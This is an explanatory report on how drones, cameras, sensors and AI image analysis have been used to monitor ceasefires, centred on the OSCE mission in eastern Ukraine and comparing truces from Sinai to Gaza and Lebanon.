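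Tests of vehicle recognition have a similar problem. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), MSTAR, a public dataset about three decades old, is still a key benchmark for radar images. Each MSTAR image has a military vehicle at its centre. A high score therefore shows that software can tell one vehicle from another, but not that it can find a howitzer in 100 square kilometres of farmland.

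General-purpose AI models can now answer questions about satellite images without special training. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the team's own system, SIREN, which identifies each building and road and then counts them with an ordinary program. SIREN's counts of destroyed homes were off by an average of 0.366 buildings per pair of images, against 0.493 for Claude, the best alternative. SIREN would answer eight questions about 100 square kilometres in about 1.6 minutes, while Claude would need about an hour and a half and GPT about four hours. An analyst can also check which buildings SIREN counted, but Gupta and colleagues think its estimates should support experts rather than replace them.

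*Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is more troubling for ceasefire monitors. The researchers showed 27 AI models images of intact buildings and asked whether any were damaged. The models wrongly reported damage in 7.4 per cent of answers. This rose to 12.6 per cent when the question named a place later struck by a disaster, and to 21.6 per cent when it also gave the disaster's date. Naming a place without a well-known disaster had the opposite effect, and the models missed more real damage.

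Leaving out the place name doesn't solve the problem, because models can guess where an image comes from. For images from countries without recent major conflict, models with public weights reported damage in 19.3 per cent of answers when they guessed a conflict-affected country, and in 6.9 per cent otherwise. A model that has learned about the war in Ukraine might well report fresh damage in a Ukrainian village that nobody has shelled. Telling models to rely only on the image greatly reduced the effect of the place and date, but it also lowered the share of real damage they detected by 21.3 percentage points.

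### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitoring system picks up 10,000 signals a day, 50 of which are real violations. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other signals. Each day it will flag about 47 violations and about 100 of the 9,950 other signals. Only about a third of the alarms will be real, even though the detector makes few mistakes on either kind of signal.

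Most alarms are false because violations are rare. Before the alarm, the odds that a signal is a violation are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A violation is 95 times as likely as an innocent signal to set off the detector, so an alarm raises the odds to 95 to 199, a probability of about 32 per cent.

*Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example. If 100 of 100,000 images show destruction, a detector that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the rest will be right in only 0.6 per cent of its alarms. In a test with equal numbers of destroyed and intact buildings, 86 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Even in Aleppo in September 2016, only 2.8 per cent of images of populated areas contained a building that UNOSAT had classed as destroyed. A developer's score is therefore of little use to a mission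 unless violations were about as common in the test as the mission expects them to be.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, and the system raises an alarm only when both sensors report a violation. Each day, the system then raises alarms for about 45 real violations and one innocent signal, so about 98 per cent of the alarms are real, but it misses about five violations instead of two or three.

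### When sensors make the same mistake

The figure of 98 per cent holds only if the two sensors' false alarms have unrelated causes. A thunderstorm produces a flash followed by a bang, which is what a camera and a microphone would record from a gun. If the second sensor confirmed 30 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 30 false alarms would remain alongside the 45 real violations, and only 60 per cent of the alarms would be real. Someone could also fake shelling by setting off a buried charge, which could trigger a microphone and a seismometer together. Both would correctly record an explosion, but it would not have come from a shell.

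*Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), a study of tremors after North Korean nuclear tests, puts the chance of a false event at three stations at about 3 in 10 trillion. This figure holds only if false detections occur at random times, so a storm or a burst of mining could invalidate it.

Combining several programs that analyse the same data also helps, but only with mistakes that they don't share. When Liao and Lee kept only the events that at least two of their five associators had found, false events fell to 4.2 per cent for ordinary earthquakes and 11.5 per cent for the aftershocks. In the ordinary set, 27 per cent of the events with only two votes were false, compared with 1 per cent of those with all five. But if two associators put an earthquake in the same wrong place, the vote did not remove the error. Chen and colleagues had less success with a majority vote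 among their 27 AI models. Even with the vote, naming the place and date raised false reports by 12.3 percentage points, because many models made the same errors.

People therefore still have to review the results. At ten minutes each, the 147 daily alarms from a single sensor would take more than 24 hours to review, or about three eight-hour shifts. The 46 alarms from two independent sensors would take about one shift. Staffing can become a bottleneck. Qorbani reports that the number of analysts in the test-ban network has not kept pace with the number of events.

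Reviewers can also improve the software. *PulseSatellite* (Logar, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) describes a UN tool that maps shelters in refugee camps. An analyst corrects part of the map, and the software retrains on the corrections. In tests, this raised the completeness of the maps from 77.3 to 94.7 per cent.

Human review can fail too, especially without local knowledge. Van Den Hoek told Sharp about a satellite image that spread online as supposed evidence of dozens of bodies at El Fasher in Sudan. The image was from 2022, before the war, and showed cattle around a tree.

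### Who fired?

Attribution usually starts with finding the launch point. Radar can trace a shell's path back to the gun, and microphones can locate the muzzle blast. Without either, investigators rely on the crater. On soft ground, a mortar round's fragments cut the grass and groove the soil on the side it came from, while the far edge of the crater is often undercut. This gives a direction, but at a range of four kilometres, a five-degree error shifts the estimated launch point sideways by 350 metres. Hard ground, rain and souvenir hunters can all spoil the evidence.

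Distance is harder to work out. Without air resistance and over level ground, a mortar round travels *R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed, *θ* is both its launch angle and its angle of descent, and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the crater shows that a round came down at 60 degrees. At a launch speed of 150 metres a second, the mortar was 2 kilometres away. At 250 metres a second, it was 5.5 kilometres away. Crews change the speed by adding or removing propellant, so the crater alone doesn't show which distance is right. If the line of contact is three kilometres from the garden in that direction, a mortar 2 kilometres away was on the garden's own side, and one 5.5 kilometres away was across the line.

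A measured launch point can leave the same doubt. Suppose microphones place a mortar 500 metres beyond the line, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 400 metres. If monitors have no other reason to suspect either side, the chance that the mortar was on the near side is still 11 per cent. With a measured distance of 100 metres the chance is 40 per cent, and with 1,000 metres it is below 1 per cent. The line may also have moved since monitors last mapped it. An attack drone is harder to trace than a mortar because it can turn in flight and strike from any direction.

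Even an exact launch point doesn't prove who fired. A small team could cross the line with a light mortar, or an army could shell a village on its own side and blame its enemy. False-flag attacks are easiest close to the line, where it is also hardest to tell from sensor data which side the round came from. Fragments may not help, because both armies in Ukraine have used mortars of Soviet design. Drone footage of the crew arriving or leaving would be stronger evidence, as would ammunition records and separate interviews with the soldiers. Software can search hours of footage for a vehicle near the launch point, but investigators have to judge whether a witness is lying.

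Monitors may also decline to name a side for political reasons. Verjee and Sticher explain that the SMM avoided direct attribution even when its evidence allowed it to infer who was responsible, partly because it needed the approval of states including Russia to continue. Western governments then mostly condemned violations by the Russian-backed separatists, while Russia and its allies emphasised Ukrainian ones. Verjee and Sticher want any new mission to have explicit authority to attribute violations publicly whenever it can. That authority would be valuable, but Russia would have the same reason to oppose it as before.

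### Which violations deserve a report?

How sure monitors need to be depends on what they will do with the finding. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* recommends weighing the harm of missing a real event against the harm of creating false ones. If a false accusation would do 19 times as much harm as staying silent about a real violation, monitors should accuse a side only when they are more than 95 per cent sure. If a needless telephone call does a quarter as much harm as ignoring a real attack, they should call whenever the probability of an attack is above 20 per cent.

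In the earlier example, an alarm from a single sensor has a 32 per cent probability of being a real violation, so it would justify a call but not an accusation. Alarms from two independent sensors raise that probability to 98 per cent. But if the estimated launch point is 500 metres beyond the line, the chance that the launch came from the suspected side's territory is only 89 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 87 per cent, which is still too low for an accusation.

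The decision depends on how much a violation matters as well as how certain monitors are that it happened. The SMM sometimes counted hundreds or thousands of violations a day, and Verjee and Sticher conclude that these figures did little to improve compliance. Monitors could prioritize incidents that harm civilians, involve banned heavy weapons, hit a water or power plant, or form part of a pattern. For example, ten howitzers arriving in a forbidden area over three nights suggest that someone ordered them there, whereas a single one may be a crew's mistake.

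The minor incidents still belong in the record, since a sudden rise in rifle fire along one stretch of the line may come before something worse. Daily totals can be misleading, however, because a mission that installs ten more microphones will probably record more shots even if the soldiers fire no more than before. A fair comparison uses the same sensors on both dates and allows for the hours when they were out of order.

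## What did drones and cameras achieve in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022?

The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (SMM) used drones and cameras on a larger scale than any earlier ceasefire mission. They detected much that its patrols would have missed. Friedrich and Mackiewicz's *Presence without Power* (2025) reports that the mission recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations from 2016 to 2021, or nearly 700 a day. But neither side faced penalties for the violations the mission observed, and Russia invaded in February 2022.

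### A mandate older than the war

The OSCE set up the SMM on 21 March 2014, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea and before fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. The first monitors, all unarmed civilians, deployed within a day. Their mandate was to gather information, report facts about incidents and help the people involved talk to each other. Negotiators in Minsk, Belarus, then agreed on ceasefires in September 2014 and February 2015, and the SMM took on monitoring them. The OSCE never updated the mandate, mainly for fear that its 57 states, which take decisions by consensus, would fail to agree on a new one.

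The ceasefire agreements gave the OSCE mission broad rights to use drones and other monitoring equipment. *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) cites the September 2014 memorandum, which banned all drones except the mission's own from a security zone at least 30 kilometres wide, half on each side of the line of contact. It also cites paragraph 3 of the February 2015 agreement, Minsk-2, which allowed the OSCE to use equipment such as satellites and drones to verify the ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the withdrawal distances ranged from about 50 kilometres for some artillery to 140 kilometres for long-range rocket launchers such as the Smerch.

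The agreements were much less clear about what counted as a violation. Alexander Hug, a former deputy chief monitor of the SMM, notes in *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology* (2024) that the texts mostly referred to a "ban on firing" or a "comprehensive ceasefire" without defining either. The mission's totals therefore included firing outside the security zone that it thought came largely from training exercises, as UNIAN reported of the 2020 figures. The parties had also never agreed exactly where the line of contact ran, so they could disagree about whether a howitzer filmed by a drone was too close to it.

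Monitoring was also limited along the border with Russia. The second Minsk agreement left out the first's provision for monitoring it. A separate OSCE mission watched two crossing points until 2021. Russia kept sole control of about 400 kilometres of the border, and Hug notes that Ukraine could not stop troops, weapons or money from crossing there.

### People and equipment

The mission had 692 monitors in September 2021, according to an OSCE status report (2021). In a 2019 video, the mission put the line of contact at about 500 kilometres, while the Kyiv Post gave 420 kilometres in a report on the mission's 2020 figures. The security zone was 30 kilometres wide, so it covered between 12,600 and 15,000 square kilometres. Even if every monitor had worked there day and night, each would have had roughly 20 square kilometres to watch, and in practice monitors also slept, took leave and filled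 posts in other parts of Ukraine.

The mission flew its first drone on 23 October 2014. Germany, France, Italy and Russia had offered military drones a few days earlier, but the mission chose civilian models under its own control. Its long-range drone was the Camcopter S-100, a small uncrewed helicopter with a range of 160 kilometres. It was the only type in the fleet with an infrared camera, and so the only one suited to night flights. A contractor supplied the pilot and a camera operator, and one of the mission's monitors usually sat beside the camera operator to say what to film.

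By 2020 the mission also had more than 50 smaller drones, which its own monitors flew. The mid-range models could fly 15 to 30 kilometres and the quadcopters 3 to 5. Nearly every patrol group had a quadcopter. The long-range drones accounted for most of the expense. In 2018 the mission awarded drone contracts worth 26.3 million euros over two years, or about an eighth of its budget of around 105 million each year.

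The mission had 24 fixed cameras by Giardullo and colleagues' count, on mounts about six metres tall. It installed the first in January 2016 at Shyrokyne, a village on the Sea of Azov, and another a few months later near Donetsk airport. Others covered crossing points and the three areas from which both sides had agreed to withdraw troops. The cameras sent pictures over an encrypted satellite link to a centre in Kyiv, where staff watched around the clock and cut clips of violations, sometimes hundreds in a day. Fixed cameras suited this conflict because the fighting kept returning to the same places. In 2020, four hotspots accounted for about 76 per cent of recorded violations.

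From June 2015 the mission also received satellite images. In 2017 the European Union's satellite centre alone delivered 510 images and analyses of subjects such as training areas, railway stations and battle damage. The mission had just two acoustic sensors. It had trouble installing them, and Giardullo and colleagues saw no clear success from them.

### Why patrols were not enough

The SMM considered night patrols too dangerous, and soldiers on both sides knew this. In July 2016 the *New York Times* compared the mission's schedule to bankers' hours. Between July and September 2019, about 60 per cent of the violations the mission recorded took place at night, and it recorded most of those with machines.

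Mines made many roads dangerous by day as well. On 23 April 2017, a patrol vehicle hit what was probably a mine near the village of Pryshyb. The explosion killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic, and injured two other people. The mission had already been flying drones for two and a half years, and Stone's death strengthened the case for expanding the programme. Some governments became more cautious about where their staff could go. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that monitors on patrol sometimes received orders to turn back.

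Soldiers at checkpoints also refused to let patrols through. Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021) gives the mission's figures for 2020, which exclude restrictions due to mines. About 96 per cent of the refusals happened in areas the Ukrainian government did not control. A drone could fly over a checkpoint, and the Minsk memorandum allowed this.

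### What the mission found

Drones made the biggest difference in finding heavy weapons. Between July and September 2019, the mission used a handful of long-range drones to find 44 per cent of the weapons it spotted in places where the agreements barred them. Patrols found 34 per cent. The other sightings came from quadcopters (14 per cent), satellite or other aerial images (7 per cent) and mid-range drones (0.4 per cent).

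The most sensitive discovery was at the border with Russia. In August and October 2018, a long-range drone filmed vehicles entering and leaving Ukraine at night on an unpaved road where there was no border crossing. One truck was carrying an armoured personnel carrier. No patrol could have been on that road at night. Russia was denying any direct part in the war at the time. The mission released the August footage, which got more than 350,000 views on YouTube.

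Patrols still found things that the drones did not. On 20 February 2021, monitors on the ground counted 21 Grad rocket launchers south-west of Luhansk, in an area where they were barred. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records 21 multiple launch rocket systems in unoccupied Luhansk region* also reports that one of the mission's long-range drones had encountered jamming the day before in another part of the separatist-held area.

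The separatist side had 80 per cent of the banned weapons the mission counted in that quarter of 2019 and 87 per cent of those it counted in 2020. These shares depend partly on where the mission looked. Separatist forces turned back far more patrols than the Ukrainian army did, which would tend to make the count on their side too low, although long-range drones may have made up for some of this. The mission also documented Ukrainian violations. In June 2019 it published a three-dimensional model, built from drone photographs, of two villages on opposite sides of the line. The model showed that both armies had placed heavy weapons close to people's homes.

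The counts of ceasefire violations are less informative than they appear. The mission counted individual explosions and bursts of fire, so one long exchange could dominate a day's figures. The OSCE's *Daily Report 299/2021* lists 583 violations in Donetsk and Luhansk regions in one day in December 2021, after 44 the day before. The mission recorded more than 325,000 violations in the first ten months of 2017, 299,633 in 2019 and 134,767 in 2020. Cameras supplied up to a third of the total in 2020 and 2021.

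### Jamming, gunfire and lasers

Both sides had agreed to let the mission fly drones, but according to Giardullo and colleagues, soldiers shot at or jammed them almost twice a week in the first two years. The original long-range drones also couldn't fly in fog or freezing weather. After several losses, the supplier ended its contract because of the risk, and the mission had no long-range drones for more than 18 months, until March 2018.

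Attacks on other equipment continued during that gap. In February 2017 men took a quadcopter from monitors at gunpoint. Later that year gunfire destroyed a newly installed camera. In October someone used a laser to blind another camera at Stanytsia Luhanska, by the only crossing point in Luhansk region. The mission publicly blamed the separatist authorities there for the laser attack.

The replacement drones came under attack almost as soon as they arrived. In June 2018 the mission filmed surface-to-air missiles being fired at one. Between 27 October 2018 and 18 April 2019 the mission lost three drones to gunfire, missiles or jamming. The first went down after detecting a Russian missile system. The contractor paid for the losses because it was liable for the aircraft.

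By 2021 jamming had become the main problem. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021) reports that in the two weeks to 7 February, soldiers shot at the mission's drones four times and probable jamming affected them 33 times, on both sides of the line of contact. From 21 March, interference also reached the long-range drones' base at Stepanivka, in government-controlled territory about 25 kilometres from the line. The jamming affected both satellite-navigation receivers on each drone.

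On 6 April, interference prevented a take-off for the first time since the programme began. According to the OSCE's *Spot Report 6/2021*, 62.5 per cent of long-range flights in the previous two months had met interference. Landing is dangerous when a drone can't determine its position, and on 9 April the crew had to bring one down in a field beside the base. Emergency landings damaged drones on 23 April and 17 May. The mission had announced the 17 May flight in advance, according to the OSCE's *Spot Report 14/2021*.

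In late June another long-range drone went out of control near the base, crashed and burned. The mission sent two quadcopters to look at the crash site, but probable jamming stopped both from reaching it (OSCE spot report, 2021).

The mission's reports generally didn't say who was responsible. Friedrich and Mackiewicz name the Russian-backed forces as the main source of attacks on its equipment. Ukrainian soldiers were also partly to blame, since some of the gunfire and jamming took place over territory their government controlled.

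### Seeing without being able to act

The SMM published its findings in detailed daily reports, but it did not say who had broken the ceasefire. One reason was that the mission needed Russia's approval. Another, according to Giardullo and colleagues, was that its mandate was to "establish and report facts".

Readers could often work out which side was responsible. If a report gave the place where a round landed and the direction it came from, they could usually tell who had fired it. For banned weapons, the name of the village was enough, because readers knew which army held it. After Stone's death, the OSCE asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body based in Switzerland, to investigate. The commission's instructions also limited it to establishing the facts, without deciding who was accountable.

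Friedrich and Mackiewicz think that naming violators could have put some pressure on Russia, but acknowledge that other specialists see attribution as unnecessary or even harmful to a ceasefire. Verjee expected attribution to make the mission's work harder but thought it might have shown both sides that violations had consequences. Someone would still have needed to act on the findings.

A joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers recorded ceasefire violations, coordinated the response to them and could contact the units involved. After Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017, monitors who saw a mortar firing could no longer ask Russian and Ukrainian officers working together to stop it. Charap and colleagues still recommend a joint commission for any new ceasefire, because such bodies have been the most useful way of settling disputes after other wars between states.

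The Minsk agreements contained no penalties for violations and no procedure for judging them. A former member of the mission told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the number of recorded violations didn't matter "if there was no political follow-up". OSCE states responded to the continuing violence partly by sending more monitors, which looked like action but didn't solve this problem. Russia repeatedly raised individual violations at every level of the talks, including in telephone calls between heads of state. This kept the negotiators busy with incidents that officers near the line should have handled.

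The mission also struggled to use everything it collected. On a normal day it received 50 to 60 patrol reports, footage from dozens of drone flights, and camera and satellite images. Patrols often couldn't get satellite images quickly, because headquarters controlled the requests and many monitors didn't know what the images could show. The mission also had trouble recruiting people who could analyse drone footage. Better software might have sped up the sorting, but it would not have reduced the layers of management between a monitor in the field and OSCE headquarters in Vienna, which at one point numbered more than eight.

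### Did the equipment change anything?

The largest fall in violence followed the negotiation of a new ceasefire, which took effect on 27 July 2020. The average number of recorded violations dropped from 623 a day to 33. The mission used the same main types of drone and camera before and after, so a change in equipment is very unlikely to explain the drop. The most likely explanation is that commanders on both sides ordered their troops to hold fire and most obeyed. Monitoring may have helped by showing each side that the other was holding fire, but it had been in place for years without a similar fall in violations.

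By September 2021 the average had risen again to more than 250 breaches a day, the highest since the new truce began, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE says September sees peak number of ceasefire breaches in Donbas* (2021). Jamming of the long-range drones also increased that year, so the mission could observe less as the ceasefire weakened.

Swissinfo reports that the mission's data made the conflict more transparent but did little to change either side's behavior, and Verjee and Sticher draw the same conclusion from its record. Friedrich and Mackiewicz go further and argue that the mission unintentionally helped stabilize a violent situation, because its presence let governments feel they were dealing with the war.

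Giardullo and colleagues are more positive. They write that monitoring deterred outright attacks and reduced human rights violations, even though it could not end the low-level fighting. Their evidence is thin, because they quote the OSCE's own assessment and don't compare watched stretches of the line with unwatched ones. The fighting might have been worse without the mission, but the violation counts can't show this, since nobody was counting where the mission had no patrols or sensors.

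Their case that the equipment protected monitors is stronger. A camera at Shyrokyne could record a night of shelling with nobody nearby, and a quadcopter could look at a minefield from above. Patrols still had to visit front-line villages to confirm who had been hurt and what had happened, and Hug regards technology as a supplement to the monitors' work.

The mission also helped arrange local truces, called "windows of silence", so that engineers could repair power lines and water systems near the front. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025) describes how these truces became important for humanitarian access, although they were not part of the original mandate. In late 2021, for example, the mission was monitoring truces for power line repairs at Staromykhailivka and for building a road near Vodiane, according to an OSCE status report (2021). Cameras and drones could help check that firing had stopped,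 but the truces depended on monitors who knew the local commanders and could talk to both sides. The truces were also short and had a clear purpose, which made them easier to keep than a general ban on firing along more than 400 kilometres of front.

The mission also left a detailed record. In 2021 it confirmed damage to 142 civilian homes and other sites, using drone photographs to find craters and identify holes in roofs and walls. The record is useful to people seeking compensation and to investigators, who can combine the locations and directions of fire with other evidence of where each unit was. It is limited because the mission could not go everywhere and had a rule against naming who fired.

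Friedrich and Mackiewicz attribute another view, that the mission's main success was to survive, to Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland (2021), who tentatively assessed its effect on the conflict under President Poroshenko. The mission lasted eight years in a war that political talks had failed to end. Hug concludes that human monitors cannot make up for a flawed agreement or for parties that don't want to keep it, and the same clearly applies to drones.

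On 23 February 2022, the last full day before the invasion, the mission recorded hundreds of violations, and one of its drones again encountered jamming. Its international staff left Ukraine when the invasion began, and Russia then voted against renewing the mission's mandate.

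## What happened at other truces watched by machines?

Sensors were monitoring truces as early as 1976, long before the Ukraine mission. Some of those truces stayed quiet for decades. At another, one side overran the whole disputed territory while a monitoring centre was operating. The cases can be compared by who ran the sensors, what the sensors monitored, who acted on the findings, and what happened.

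### Sinai, Nicosia and Tiran

In September 1975 Israel agreed to pull its troops back to the eastern ends of the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes through the mountains of western Sinai. Each side feared the other would use them for a surprise attack. The United States offered to watch the passes with up to 200 American civilians, and the Sinai Field Mission began work in February 1976.

The mission planted unattended sensors at the approaches to the passes, using technology that the US military had developed to detect trucks and troops in the Vietnam War. Some sensors detected vibrations from footsteps and vehicles, some detected sound, and some detected pressure on a buried cable. When a sensor went off, staff at a watch station looked to see what had triggered it. The mission had to report any military movement to Egypt, Israel and the UN force in the buffer zone, so neither army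 got the news first. It found few violations, most of them minor. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, and the mission stopped watching the passes in early 1980.

The task suited the sensors. An army had few other ways through the mountains, so a small number of sensor fields covered the movements that mattered. Both governments also wanted the arrangement to last, because Egypt was recovering territory and both were receiving large amounts of American aid.

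Cyprus has had a UN buffer zone from coast to coast since the 1974 war. In central Nicosia it narrows to a few metres, and soldiers on either side have thrown stones, shouted insults and fired shots at each other. When the UN cut its force by about 30 per cent in 2005, to 860 soldiers, it replaced many fixed observation posts with mobile patrols and installed cameras in Nicosia. Staff who saw an incident on screen could send a patrol, and UN officers would then raise it with the commanders on both sides.

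War has not returned to Cyprus, but the ceasefire line had been fairly quiet for decades before the UN installed cameras. The equipment let fewer soldiers do much the same job. It was less useful against people who didn't mind being seen. In August 2023, Turkish Cypriot personnel building a road near the village of Pyla used bulldozers to move UN vehicles and assaulted peacekeepers who stood in their way.

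The almost empty island of Tiran lies at the mouth of the Gulf of Aqaba, Israel's only outlet to the Red Sea. Egypt closed the strait beside it in May 1967, shortly before the Six-Day War, and observers from a multinational force outside the UN took up posts on the island in 1982. In July 2022 the United States announced that the observers would leave by the end of the year, as part of Egypt's transfer of the island to Saudi Arabia. Remote cameras were to replace them. Egypt and Israel had been at peace for more than 40 years, but Egypt held up the change, reportedly in part because of objections to the cameras.

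### Congo, Mali and Karabakh

The UN flew its first surveillance drones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in December 2013. A contractor operated the unarmed Italian aircraft from Goma, near Rwanda, to look for armed groups and watch for men and weapons crossing the border. The Congolese government welcomed them. Rwanda, which UN investigators had accused of backing the M23 rebels, objected at first.

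Unlike most ceasefire monitors, this mission could act on what it saw, because it had a brigade with orders to fight armed groups. The brigade and the Congolese army defeated the M23 a month before the first drone flight, so the drones played no part in the defeat. They did help with other work. In May 2014, for example, a drone crew spotted a boat sinking on Lake Kivu, and peacekeepers rescued survivors.

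The M23 took up arms again in late 2021. By then its backers had better equipment too, and in February 2024 someone fired a surface-to-air missile at a UN drone and missed. An internal UN document attributed the launcher to the Rwandan army. In January 2025 the rebels captured Goma, where the drones were first based.

In Mali, the UN mission and its European contingents flew drones over the north from 2013. Their work included protecting convoys and supporting a 2015 peace agreement between the government and mainly Tuareg armed groups in the north. The jihadist groups responsible for much of the violence never signed it. After military coups in 2020 and 2021, the government turned against the mission. In October 2022 it stopped authorising flights by Germany's Heron drones, and in June 2023 it demanded that the peacekeepers leave. Fighting with the northern groups resumed within months,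 and the government ended the peace agreement in January 2024.

After the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan, Russia and Turkey opened a joint monitoring centre in Azerbaijan. It had about 60 staff from each country and used drones to watch the ceasefire. Each side had an ally at the centre, since Turkey had armed and supported Azerbaijan and Russia had a defence treaty with Armenia. Russia also stationed nearly 2,000 peacekeepers in Karabakh itself.

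The centre could detect violations, but enforcement depended on whether Russia would risk fighting Azerbaijan, and by 2022 Russia's army was busy in Ukraine. Azerbaijan attacked on 19 September 2023. The peacekeepers did not stop the offensive, the Armenian forces surrendered the next day, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. The centre closed in April 2024, when there was no longer a line of contact to monitor.

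### Gaza since October 2025

The truce between Israel and Hamas took effect in October 2025 and has halted major fighting. The Board of Peace, which President Trump founded and heads, oversees the wider plan. The next steps in that plan were for Hamas to disarm, Israeli troops to withdraw and rebuilding to start, but Cornwell (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*, that it has effectively stalled.

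A week after the truce began, the US military's Middle East command (CENTCOM) set up a Civil-Military Coordination Center at Kiryat Gat in southern Israel. CENTCOM's *CMCC Grows with Representatives from 50 Nations and International Organizations* (2025) describes it as the main hub for assistance to Gaza. About 200 American personnel worked there, and US surveillance drones supported them with Israel's consent, according to The Jerusalem Post. The United States wanted its own view of Gaza rather than relying on Israeli footage. Arab News' *US staging drone flights over Gaza to monitor ceasefire* (2025) quotes a former envoy who thought the flights would have been unnecessary if the allies had fully trusted each other.

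On 31 October an MQ-9, a large long-range drone, filmed men attacking the driver of an aid truck in northern Khan Younis. They left him on the road's median and took the truck. CENTCOM's *US Drone Observes Aid Truck Looted by Hamas in Gaza* (2025) gave the driver's condition as unknown. It called the attackers "suspected Hamas operatives", although its headline omitted "suspected". The video is strong evidence of a robbery but much weaker evidence of whom the robbers worked for.

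People continued to be killed in Gaza while drones watched the ceasefire. Cornwell reported on 1 May 2026 that more than 800 Palestinians and four Israeli soldiers had been killed since the ceasefire, or about four people a day. By June the Palestinian death toll was nearly 1,000, according to Gaza health ministry figures that the UN's relief chief cited in Arab News' *Gaza ceasefire ‘failing’ as hunger, rats and rubble define daily life*.

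Better sensors would not have settled the main dispute over these deaths. Israel acknowledges the attacks and says it is responding to threats from Hamas or to people approaching the armistice line. Palestinians call this a pretext for taking more land. Drone footage could help show whether a person was armed or how close he was to the line, but someone would still have to decide whether the truce allowed the strike.

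Diplomats told Cornwell that the coordination centre had no authority to enforce the ceasefire or ensure that aid got through. Some countries had cut their visits to one a month. The diplomats expected the centre to close and a planned International Stabilization Force to take over its work, with about 40 American troops instead of 190. The Board of Peace called this report "wrong", according to The Jerusalem Post's *BoP denies rumors of Kiryat Gat base closure*. Israeli and American officials denied it less firmly in Zaken's *US anger mounts at Hamas and guarantors as Kiryat Gat command center* (2026), saying that nobody had made a final decision but that the centre had begun to transfer some operations and some foreign officers had gone home.

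The two sides also disagree about where the line is. Yellow concrete blocks mark the edge of the area Israel controls, and residents say the edge moves. In *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home* (al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj, 2026), a man in Gaza City said his family was leaving a shelter for the seventh or eighth time since the war began. Two weeks later, The Yeshiva World's *GAZA MONITORING* reported that senior Board officials believed Israel was keeping to the original line, which leaves Israel in control of about 53 per cent of the territory.

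A satellite image could show where the blocks stand on a given day, but monitors would need an agreed map to tell whether the blocks were in the right place. Kemp proposes "smart markings" for withdrawal lines, each with a light and perhaps a camera. These could make it harder to move a line unnoticed, but only if the camera's images go to someone other than the army that moves the blocks.

In August 2026, one of Israel's own drones over Gaza filmed people digging and moving a concealed bucket. *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line* (Ganot, 2026) identifies them as Hamas members. Reservists complained that tighter ceasefire rules stopped them from striking. Their worry is understandable, since the bucket may have held explosives, but a truce can't last long if each army may bomb whatever looks suspicious on its own screen. The soldiers needed a third party that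 could take the footage and get someone to the spot to check.

A roadmap that Hamas and other Palestinian factions accepted on 30 July 2026 provides for a verification committee. According to the text reproduced by the Center for Israel Education (2026), the committee must certify that both parties have kept their commitments in one phase before the next begins. It would also observe violations through an "enhanced monitoring mechanism". The committee's members come from the Board, the stabilisation force and the guarantors, which the Board's May report lists as Egypt, Qatar, Türkiye and the United States. *Flawed design*, an opinion article in DT Next, argues that earlier Gaza agreements appointed nobody to judge whether a step was complete, and that a workable agreement needs an arbiter both sides accept and a set procedure for breaches.

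The new monitoring mechanism started work in August, and the Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, promised that "every verified violation will be addressed", but the political agreement behind the mechanism was already weakening. According to Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises*, the Board backtracked on the roadmap after Israel objected.

By November the Board was warning that the truce could collapse. Its report blamed both sides, criticising Israel's strikes and restrictions on supplies as well as Hamas's military activity (Lee and Amiri, 2026, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*). The Board asked the UN Security Council to press the parties. On 30 November Mladenov told the council that Israeli strikes were continuing daily and that the factions' promise to disarm remained untested. Israel had signed an agreement on the stabilisation force's legal status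 only the day before, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. Nearly 14 months into the truce, the force that was supposed to help verify it still had no announced date for its first deployment.

### Southern Lebanon as the UN force prepares to leave

In southern Lebanon, monitors often record drone flights as violations. The UN force there, UNIFIL, watches the Blue Line, which the UN drew in 2000 to confirm Israel's withdrawal, and counts flights by Israeli aircraft into Lebanese airspace. Over four days at the turn of July and August 2026, peacekeepers recorded 125 air violations lasting more than 418 hours in total, according to UN News' *Israel violates Lebanese airspace, kills over two dozen in Gaza* (2026). Over 96 hours, that is an average of more than four aircraft overhead at any moment. Some were armed drones flying near or above UN positions.

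Israel regards such flights as necessary to watch Hezbollah, the armed group it fought in 2024 and again in 2026, while Lebanon considers them breaches of its sovereignty. An earlier ceasefire, in November 2024, set up a committee chaired by the United States, in which France, the UN force and the Lebanese and Israeli armies dealt with complaints. Israel still carried out strikes almost daily. Hezbollah joined the regional war in March 2026, and by early August the Lebanese authorities had counted more than 4,300 dead.

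Peacekeepers who act against a drone can become targets themselves. In October 2025 a UN patrol near Kfar Kila brought down an Israeli drone that it judged to be flying aggressively. Another Israeli drone then dropped a grenade nearby, and a tank fired towards the peacekeepers. Nobody was hurt. Israel said the first drone was on a routine flight and posed no threat.

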